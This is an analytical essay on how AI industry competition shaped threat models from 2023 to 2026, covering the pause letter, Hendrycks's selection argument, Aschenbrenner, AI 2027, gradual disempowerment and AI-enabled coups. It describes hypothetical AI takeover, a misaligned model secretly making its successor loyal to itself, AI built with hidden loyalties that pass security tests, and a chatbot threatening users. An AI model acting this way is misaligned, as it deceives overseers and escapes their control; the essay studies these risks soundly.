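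Before ChatGPT, researchers had studied AI races mostly through game theory and the Cold War. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft dated the month ChatGPT appeared, was about states that deploy a technology before they know how to use it safely. A few months later, researchers could observe companies racing and could quote their executives.

### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand or reliably control. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause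 in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) said ChatGPT had helped start a race between Microsoft and Google.

The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. These terms make sense if companies are racing, because a company that stops alone loses ground, and one that can't check on its rivals has to consider that they may still be training.

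But the letter doesn't explain how a race leads to catastrophe. The dangers it lists include propaganda, the loss of jobs, and machines that replace humanity, and its notes cite older works such as *Superintelligence*. Most of these dangers would remain if only one company were developing AI. The letter uses the race to explain why nobody was planning for them, and its evidence for the race is what had happened in "recent months".

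No major laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He felt that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". The 2013 race model would predict this, but executives could also blame competitors when talking to a campaigner without wanting a pause themselves. Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year, which is consistent with either explanation.

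### Competition as natural selection

That same month, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, described the mechanism missing from the letter. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argued that competition between companies and between armies would produce AIs that act against human interests, even if many developers tried to prevent it.

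The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new versions on old ones or on a rival's, and drop the ones that sell badly. Hendrycks then argued that selfish systems would spread fastest. By "selfish" he meant any behavior that helps an AI spread at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. For example, an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes earn its owner more.

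Hendrycks relied on the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is how strongly an individual has the trait, w is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The trait becomes more common if individuals with more of it leave more successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI agent in a hundred will break the law when it can get away with it, and that such agents spread 10% faster per generation than the rest. They will be the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if a generation lasts a month.

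Such agents die out instead if courts and customers punish their owners reliably enough that the agents spread more slowly than others. The full equation has a second term for changes between one version and the next, which would include a developer's deliberate corrections. Hendrycks expected competition to weaken those corrections. He may be right, but he had no measurement of either term, so the equation can identify what the outcome depends on but can't predict it.

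His evidence that competition was already eroding safety came from the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but two decades later AlphaZero taught itself to play. ChatGPT learned things its makers had not intended, and within days of its release users had gotten it to explain how to build a bomb. Newer systems are harder to inspect, but competition isn't needed to explain why. Deep learning worked better, so a monopolist would probably have switched to it too.

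Hendrycks's argument does draw on the market of 2023. Natural selection needs a varied population, and he expected there to be many useful AIs, "as is the case now". He also gave reasons that don't depend on that market, such as that different users want different things and that groups of AI systems make more accurate predictions than single ones. His paper opens with a happy story in which one laboratory discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that few others bother to develop their own, so its trustworthy researchers shape almost every AI in the world. Hendrycks presented this as the good outcome but thought it highly improbable, whereas OpenAI's founders had feared something close to it in 2015.

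### Races as the likeliest cause of catastrophe

Three months later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed an AI race as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, accidents inside organizations, and AIs that escape control. They judged that failure to stop these races was the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. This was a claim about probability, so races had gained plausibility as well as attention, at least for these three researchers.

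They treated races as a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. In their military example, commanders believe that a new AI weapon carries a 10% risk of human extinction, but that they have a 99% chance of losing a war without it. If E is how bad they consider extinction and L how bad they consider defeat, and the weapon would prevent defeat, they will build it when

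0.10E < 0.99L,

that is, when they think defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. People who regard a war as a fight for survival may well think so. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues called enmity, and the reasoning would have been the same in 1962.

In discussing companies, Hendrycks and colleagues combined old accidents with recent news. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried out a new model to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. The Boeing case suggests that one strong rival is enough to create this pressure. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly. Airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying is extremely safe, partly because of strict regulation. The paper's proposed remedies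 include safety regulation, international coordination, and public control of general-purpose AI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today" when the company launched its new search engine. Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". Within weeks of the launch, the search engine's chatbot had threatened users. Hendrycks and colleagues also pointed out that OpenAI had moved from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to keep up with richer rivals, and that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded to focus more on safety, had come to believe in the "necessity of commercialization".

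The mechanism would still stand without the news, but the news is evidence about whether AI companies would behave as the mechanism predicts, which nobody could have checked in 2013.

### What companies did under pressure

The race model assumed that each team knows how dangerous its AI is and accepts some of that danger to win. Schillace's email describes a different attitude, in which safety problems are real but can wait. This was largely true for a chatbot, since Microsoft cut the permitted length of conversations within days of the bad publicity. But putting off safety problems would be disastrous with a system whose first serious failure was irreversible, and a company used to repairing products after launch may not notice when it has built one it can't repair.

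At least one company did more than the minimum on safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and reported spending six months making it safer before release. It was able to wait, perhaps because no other company had a comparable model. Bostrom had expected a leading developer to use its extra time this way. But Microsoft was already running a version of GPT-4 in Bing before OpenAI released the model under its own name, so OpenAI's caution could protect people only if Microsoft was cautious too.

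In November 2023 researchers also saw a safeguard inside a company tested. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had the legal power to put the mission before profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The race model treated each team as a single decision-maker, so it left out employees with valuable shares and an investor ready to hire them all.

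Google's recovery also counted against the more alarming race scenarios. Google was slow to respond to ChatGPT and looked far behind, but it was competing strongly again about eighteen months later. The model's worst results assume that coming second ends the contest, but at least for products, it did not.

### Seventeen interviews during the race

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organization FAR AI published in 2024, gives some idea of whether races had become specialists' main explanation of how AI could cause a catastrophe. It reports interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 with 17 AI safety experts, including technical researchers, a legal scholar, and a campaigner for a pause. The interviewer chose them for seniority and varied opinions, but also because they were easy to reach. All of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI could be an existential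 risk, and nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available.

The most common scenario was still takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its operators'. Seven respondents accepted it to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer asked only two people whether they expected one AI in control or many, and both thought one was more likely. Four respondents expected a very fast transition to human-level AI and beyond, while one thought it unlikely. These are minimum counts, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone.

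Respondents mainly treated competition as the reason a dangerous system would get built. Four stressed recklessness at companies that keep their models proprietary. David Krueger thought the underlying issue was that humanity is very bad at global coordination, and that if this continued, something like a conventional superintelligence would eventually emerge and take over. Nora Belrose, by contrast, gave takeover about a 1% chance and was more worried about extreme, permanent inequality, which she put at about 5%.

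Five respondents thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic existed, although concern about safety had played some part in the founding of all three. Daniel Filan compared this to finding that climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies. But of the people who discussed a pause, only one was in favor, and three thought campaigning for it was a mistake.

Filan also described anchoring on technology rather than on the market. When AlphaGo was the exciting breakthrough, many people expected the first general AI to resemble it. Now they expected it to resemble a language model, and he wondered whether they were making the same mistake. Seven respondents expected human-level AI to come from something like GPT-4. Two of them said it made sense to focus on that possibility regardless of how likely it was, because researchers can't study a system that doesn't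 exist yet.

### Why months might matter between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded from working at OpenAI that private companies should not be in charge of superintelligence. According to the New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over a safety document he had shown to outsiders. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

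The essay *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the country that came first would dominate. Once AI could do research, its owner would have the equivalent of billions of scientists, and a century of military progress might take less than a decade. The essay compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a hundred hours of ground fighting.

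A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty or thirty, but a lead of three months would be worth only two and a half years. For three months to be worth twenty years, progress would have to be eighty times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner therefore made his most dramatic claim, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", conditional on a rapid intelligence explosion. The leader might then have vastly superhuman AI while its rival was still at human level, and could use it to disable the rival's forces by hacking.

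Kokotajlo had made a similar calculation in 2019, then realized that a lead measured in years shrinks if the follower can use the leader's discoveries. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal those discoveries. His argument therefore depended on American laboratories tightening their security, as he demanded, because otherwise there might be no lead to exploit.

He also wanted a lead for safety. A two-year lead would let the United States slow down at a critical moment to make sure its AI was under control, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all". He dismissed an early treaty as fanciful because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it. He proposed that the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept limits on superintelligence, backed by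 American power.

This combines the race scenario with the singleton. The winner of the race gets a decisive strategic advantage, but whether it can control what it has built depends on how close the race is. The result nearly fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since one authority could stop any challenge to its supremacy, although other governments would still run their own countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly cites Aschenbrenner as an exponent of what it calls the dominance doctrine. According to the paper, this doctrine differs from the belief that superintelligence will cause extinction mainly because its supporters expect the developer to keep control.

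Aschenbrenner predicted that competition among American companies would end as well. In *IV. The Project* he expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government effort by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to let a start-up's chief executive command something like a nuclear arsenal, and wrote that the special governance structures of AI laboratories had "collapsed the first time they were tested".

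Aschenbrenner's case drew on more than the state of the market in 2024, when several American companies were competing and, by his own account, Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He argued that China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing algorithms. His historical model was the Manhattan Project. He took one argument from the commercial race, when he likened dismissing China to dismissing Google after ChatGPT came out. The comparison is weak because Google had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT and owned enormous computing power, whereas the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

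In 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls did not fit the security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

Aschenbrenner's premises can also support the opposite advice. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race increases the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. A state that is about to lose everything has little reason to delay an attack, and Aschenbrenner expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, careful safety work often came to nothing because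 a state that was behind started a conflict near the end. The players also tended to portray AI companies as less responsible than either the American or the Chinese government. These results reflect the players' beliefs about states and companies, and real ones may act differently.

### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Another objection was that essays like Aschenbrenner's could bring about the contest they describe. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had made this case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, before the commercial race in chatbots began. They considered the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict, and suggested looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

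A simple game with invented payoffs shows how talk of a race could start one. Two countries each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3 − p. Holding back is better as long as p is below one third. An influential essay that raises p from 20% to 40% would therefore start a race, even if the rival had no plans for one.

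Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 because the winner gets a decisive advantage. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so talk about the rival doesn't affect the choice. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether leaders believe in a decisive advantage, and talk can influence that belief too.

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh focused on this belief and warned that the story of a race towards decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling. He still called it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI would at some point let the leader hold its position indefinitely. But the story requires several things to be true together, including that AI speeds up AI research and that a large enough lead never closes.

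Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes technology companies promoting an AI race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The companies had a motive, since a country that fears losing is less likely to regulate them. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, called Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

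The usual reply is that the rivalry was real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had accepted much of this argument in 2018, writing that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and well before Aschenbrenner's essay.

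But the essay did spread the idea of a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favors greater government involvement, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for years and that Aschenbrenner brought it into the mainstream. A commission that advises the US Congress on China later formally recommended such a project. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the plan treats AI as a contest with a single winner. The talk of a Manhattan Project may not have caused the policy, because officials already had reasons to worry about China.

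One can accept that the rivalry is real without accepting the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument. A Lowy Institute commentary from January 2026 describes Chinese developers as close behind and still in pursuit, but doubts that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage. It argues that if American laboratories got there first, Chinese ones would probably follow soon after, and compares this to the United States losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible. It also argues that deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the opponent does.

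## 2025: opposite scenarios drawn from the same market

Between January and April 2025, researchers published four prominent accounts of how people could lose control of their future, either to AI or to the few who command it. In one, no developer leads, and in another, rival states stop each other from leading. A third follows a company months ahead of its competitors, and in the fourth, a handful of officials or executives have sole control of an AI workforce. The researchers were all observing the same industry, so 2025 is an unusually good test of how much the market shapes a threat model.

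### One Chinese model, several estimates of the lead

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had lost 17% of its value in a day. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the conventional wisdom until then was that the United States held a decisive advantage, partly because its companies could afford so much computing power. Observers compared the shock to the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

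DeepSeek's R1 made the American lead look smaller, but the size of the gap depends on which models and release dates one compares. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out about a month earlier, in December 2024. The gap is four months if one counts from OpenAI's September preview of o1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3, the model from which DeepSeek had built R1, was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older.

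Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was no surprise. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less to train than an American model from a year earlier, and he thought DeepSeek had done no better than that. CSIS's March report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, agreed that the performance fitted existing trends and that the surprise was that it came from a Chinese laboratory. R1 was thus a good reason to revise one's views about who could compete, but not about how fast the field was moving.

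People drew opposite lessons about the future from DeepSeek. Amodei thought it made American export controls on chips more important. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, which he guessed was a third to a half of what a major American company had. But he expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, he expected a bipolar world. Otherwise the United States and its allies would lead alone for a time, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might instead be speeding China up by pushing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei had a commercial interest in the question, since his company competes with DeepSeek.

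Amodei also warned against reading too much into the number of companies at the frontier. The training method behind R1 was new and still cheap to apply, so several companies could produce good reasoning models for the moment, but he expected this to end as spending rose. Chinese developers have continued to compete since then, but from behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, which is within Amodei's original range.

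A lead of seven or nine months might be worth very little or almost everything, depending on how much AI improves and what governments and competitors do in that time.

### A catastrophe that needs no leader

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which lead time is irrelevant. The paper came out in the same month as R1, so they had probably written most of it before DeepSeek drew wide attention.

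They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labor is about 60%, so people buy most of what the economy makes, largely with money they earned by making it. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers likewise has a reason to educate its citizens and give them some say.

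AI that does most jobs better and more cheaply would gradually remove the need for people. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Wages fall, so households have less to spend and businesses have less reason to make what households want. People stop training for careers that AI may soon take over, which makes employers more dependent on AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits can ignore its citizens, and companies use their growing wealth to lobby for more automation.

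Both versions could arise without an AI that plots against anyone. In the milder one, people become richer but control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can no longer afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues assume incremental progress to show that catastrophe doesn't depend on a sudden jump, which is different from forecasting that progress will be slow. They don't specify how many AI developers there are because, as in Critch's production web, the competition that matters is among the businesses and governments that use AI. Their paper adds an explanation of why institutions that work well now might stop working.

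*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is fair for a scenario that lasts decades, because if most voters were losing their incomes, they might stop companies from building the next generation of AI while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that pressure in one system spreads to the others, so economic losses would also weaken people's political power. The outcome depends on whether people notice what is happening before they lose that power, which their paper does not estimate.

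### Rival states that can wreck each other's projects

In March, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described a far more dangerous technology and a more stable world. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. Hendrycks's 2023 work had dealt with companies as well as armies, but the main actors in the 2025 paper were states.

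In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the danger begins with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all AI research without human help. For example, a developer might build an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person and make 10,000 copies of it, matching the raw working speed of a million people. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The first state to do this might gain a "strategic monopoly", similar to what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, but it would also be likely to lose control of its AI.

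Either outcome would threaten the survival of every other state, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying, then have insiders or hackers covertly degrade a model's training. They could then escalate to overt cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. A state could try to protect its data center by building it underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, and the builders and staff could still include saboteurs.

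Aschenbrenner had used similar premises about speed to argue that the United States should win the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that it couldn't safely try, because satellites would easily spot an American Manhattan Project for AI, and China would not wait to see whether the result was American domination or a disaster.

The paper gives no figure for lead time because it argues that rivals wouldn't tolerate a large lead. But deterrence depends on rivals noticing in time. If research is running at ten times the normal pace, a recursion produces twenty months of progress in the two months a rival might need to discover and disable it. The paper recommends inspections and agreed limits partly to reduce guesswork about what rivals are doing.

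This account also relies more than the others on a physical feature of the industry in 2025. Frontier models required enormous numbers of chips in a few large data centers, which gave saboteurs a target. If a small, hidden cluster were enough, deterrence would be much weaker. Amodei expected companies to spend the savings from efficiency gains like DeepSeek's on training larger models, so those gains may not lead to smaller clusters.

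The same paper also briefly describes a gradual disempowerment scenario, which ends when nobody can switch the machines off without wrecking the economy. Hendrycks and two colleagues found both routes to losing control plausible, so a single view of the market was compatible with two quite different scenarios.

### One company a few months ahead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. China then merges its best researchers into a single project around DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

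By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but that gap has become extremely valuable. OpenBrain's AIs make its research 25 times faster than it would be with humans alone, so two months of its work are worth

2 × 25 = 50 months,

or about four years of research at the old pace. DeepCent has half as much computing power and a speedup of only 10, so it would need five months to do the same work. Without the speedups, a company two months behind would be a close competitor.

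Kokotajlo withdrew his 2019 argument because of the objection that shared public research shrinks a leader's lead. The story partly answers that objection. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses them to do the research, so followers can't benefit unless they steal.

OpenBrain's fourth major model, Agent-4, turns out to be misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and answers that looked honest, whether or not they were. OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design its successor, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. In the first of the scenario's two endings, the race continues and AI takes over. The second is more hopeful.

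DeepSeek's release directly influenced the numbers. A footnote to the six-month gap compares R1 with o1 and says the true gap was probably wider than the one month between their releases, because OpenAI had presumably had a similar model internally for some time. The scenario gives no comparable calculation for the three-to-nine-month range. It attributes China's lag mainly to a chip shortage.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. This method carries today's market into the future unless the writers think of a reason for it to change, which makes it especially prone to anchoring. They did include some changes, such as the Chinese merger and an American plan to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's competitors, and they started over many times. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in the podcast interview AXRP's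 *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, so the gaps between companies are better read as assumptions of one scenario than as firm estimates.

The scenario includes a small test of the deterrence theory that Hendrycks and colleagues had published a month earlier. After the theft, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious damage because China has cut its main data center off from outside networks. Both groups pictured two superpowers with a few giant data centers each, but they disagreed about how hard it is to break into one.

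### A few people inside a few projects

Twelve days after *AI 2027*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which the threat comes from people who use AI to seize power. The three work at Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, so anyone who wants to seize power has to win people over. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check, even in an established democracy.

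They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey one person.
- Someone builds AI systems with a secret loyalty. They pass every security test and then help with a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few officials or executives have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

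The secret loyalty could pass from one generation of AI to the next. A chief executive who has replaced most staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, and that model would then help design its successors. The process is nearly the same in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. The accounts differ in whether the new model serves an executive or an AI, and that difference does not depend on how many companies are in the market.

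Of the four accounts, this one draws most explicitly on concentration. Davidson and colleagues note that only a few organizations, run by a small number of people, develop frontier AI. They expect higher costs, government control or automated research to narrow the group further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, points out that faster-than-exponential growth would widen an initial lead, as it does in Bostrom's growth model. The leader could also buy up minerals or sites for power stations before others recognized their value.

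Their remedies would use competition as a safeguard. Developers would share their best systems with several outside groups, and governments would buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. These measures would protect better against secret loyalties and exclusive access than against a president who orders each supplier to build robots that obey only the president.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an April report on how companies use models they haven't released, raised the same worry as Forethought. It described a scenario in which only an executive and a few trusted researchers have access to the company's next system.

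### The assumptions side by side

| Account | Projects, and why | Lead time, and why | Takeoff, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | No number, because the pressure comes from competition among users of AI | None needed, because nobody has to win | Incremental, to show that no sudden jump is required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A few, which rival states treat as matters of national security | No figure, because rivals would sabotage a project that got far ahead | Perhaps a decade of progress in a year, because AI does all the research |
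| Kokotajlo and colleagues | One leader, several American followers and one merged Chinese project, because chips are scarce and China pools its own | 3 to 9 months at first, then 2 for China, because it steals a model | Months, because AI speeds up AI research |
| Davidson and colleagues | A few, because of cost and possible government control | No figure, but enough for exclusive access in one of the three routes | No fixed speed, though automated research could widen the leader's advantage |

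### Doubts that anyone would gain a decisive lead

Three of the four accounts treat a decisive advantage as a real possibility. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum questioned this in July in *Against racing to AGI*. They argued that a race needs a finishing line, and that countries don't race for the highest GDP because nobody can win permanently. Without a decisive advantage, the countries behind the leader can catch up, and together they remain too strong for it to dominate.

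They also listed five kinds of catastrophe, including a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a preventive war, and a gradual handover of power. In their view, these dangers rest on very different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. A reader can therefore give some credence to each of the four accounts, though they can't all describe the next ten years. Some could also happen in sequence. For example, if sabotage kept every state from automating AI research, the delay might leave time for people to lose their influence gradually.

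*Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which AGI arrives within a few years end with a single winner. Either the laboratories join forces with a government, or one AI escapes and takes over. This is partly because short timelines give smaller developers less time to catch up and open-source projects less time to improve.

The post lists DeepSeek, open models and more efficient hardware as forces that favor many actors, and expensive computing and nationalization as forces that favor a few. It concludes that current developments are compatible with either outcome. The Foresight Institute, whose grants the post advertises, funds decentralized technology and so has a stake in the argument. But the list is useful because it shows how much evidence a reader can find for either outcome in the same market.

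Multipolar scenarios can also involve many AI systems rather than many companies. In December, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggested in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence might first appear in a group of AI agents with different skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. They called this "patchwork AGI" and proposed testing agents in controlled markets with audits and reputations. All five worked at Google DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders had once expected to produce a single ruling AI.

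Their proposal is close to Drexler's 2019 vision of AI services, but puts more emphasis on what could go wrong when the services interact. They considered it urgent because companies were rapidly deploying agents that could use tools and communicate with one another. So the industry's products influenced them, but its concentration may not have, because the same problems could arise even if one company owned every agent in the group.

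### Why one market produced four scenarios

If market structure determined which scenario researchers found plausible, these four groups should have agreed more than they did. The comparison isn't a proper experiment, since the groups chose their own questions and these texts stand out partly because they differ. It also can't rule out a weaker influence, in which each group noticed a different part of the industry. Kulveit and colleagues concentrated on the businesses that use AI, Hendrycks and colleagues on data centers, Kokotajlo and colleagues on the gap between developers, and Davidson and colleagues on the people in charge. But if researchers can draw all four scenarios from one market, knowing its structure doesn't help much in predicting which one a researcher will choose.

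Their assumptions about self-improvement explain more. If AI research did not speed itself up, OpenBrain's two-month lead would be an ordinary commercial advantage, and rival states would have less reason to resort to bombing. If it sped up as much as *AI 2027* supposes, there would hardly be time for a gradual loss of influence over decades. Amadori and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely, in that people who believe superintelligence will probably cause extinction also tend to expect automated research to accelerate AI dramatically.

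The groups also made different assumptions about human institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues expected governments to find and stop a dangerous project in time, whereas the American government in *AI 2027* protects the leading company because it fears China. Kulveit and colleagues expected institutions to follow their incentives even when those incentives no longer favored people. Davidson and colleagues thought constitutional checks depend on humans who can refuse orders. None of them could have learned which view was right from a company's market share or benchmark ranking.

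The market more likely influenced what the four accounts have in common. In each of them, AI is a workforce that businesses or governments can copy and use in place of people, and competition pushes them to do so quickly. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pictured one mind rewriting itself in a basement. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly replaced that picture with "a population of AIs" that designs the next generation. Drexler had reached a similar idea before companies sold AI agents, so the market didn't create it. But by 2025 companies were selling agents as assistants and programmers, which probably made a workforce the obvious way to imagine advanced AI.

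None of the four accounts centers on a long pause in AI progress or a cheap discovery by an unknown group. Both would have been hard to imagine in a year when companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers and releasing better models every few months. If either happened, all four could be wrong in the same way, and readers could not have predicted that from the disagreements among them.

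## 2026: a small leading group and renewed concern about concentrated power

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether any developer would keep a lead for long. By late 2026, three companies led, but none was far ahead of the other two, and many others were some months behind.

### Three leaders and dozens of followers

In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index of general ability, and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta may have been closer than these scores suggest, because the 44 is for the standard version of Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also excluded Meta from the leading group, calling the frontier "largely a contest among just three companies": Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

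According to Gul, dozens of companies in China produce competitive models, many of them open-weight. The electronics maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

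How concentrated the industry is depends on the measure. Three developers qualify as frontier developers if their models can be a few months behind the best, and perhaps dozens qualify if their models can be most of a year behind. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the three leaders had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. One estimate put the gap between American and Chinese models at up to nine months.

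Computing power is much more concentrated, at least between countries. According to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of

75² + 15² = 5,850,

although several companies divide up the American share. Sales are harder to pin down. OpenRouter counts the text that models process, not what customers pay for it, and it misses everyone who buys directly from a developer. A cheap model can have a fifth of the traffic and a far smaller share of the money.

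So someone who fears a single winner can accurately cite the three leaders and the American chips, while someone who expects many powerful actors can cite Xiaomi and Meituan just as accurately.

### Anthropic's evidence on self-improvement

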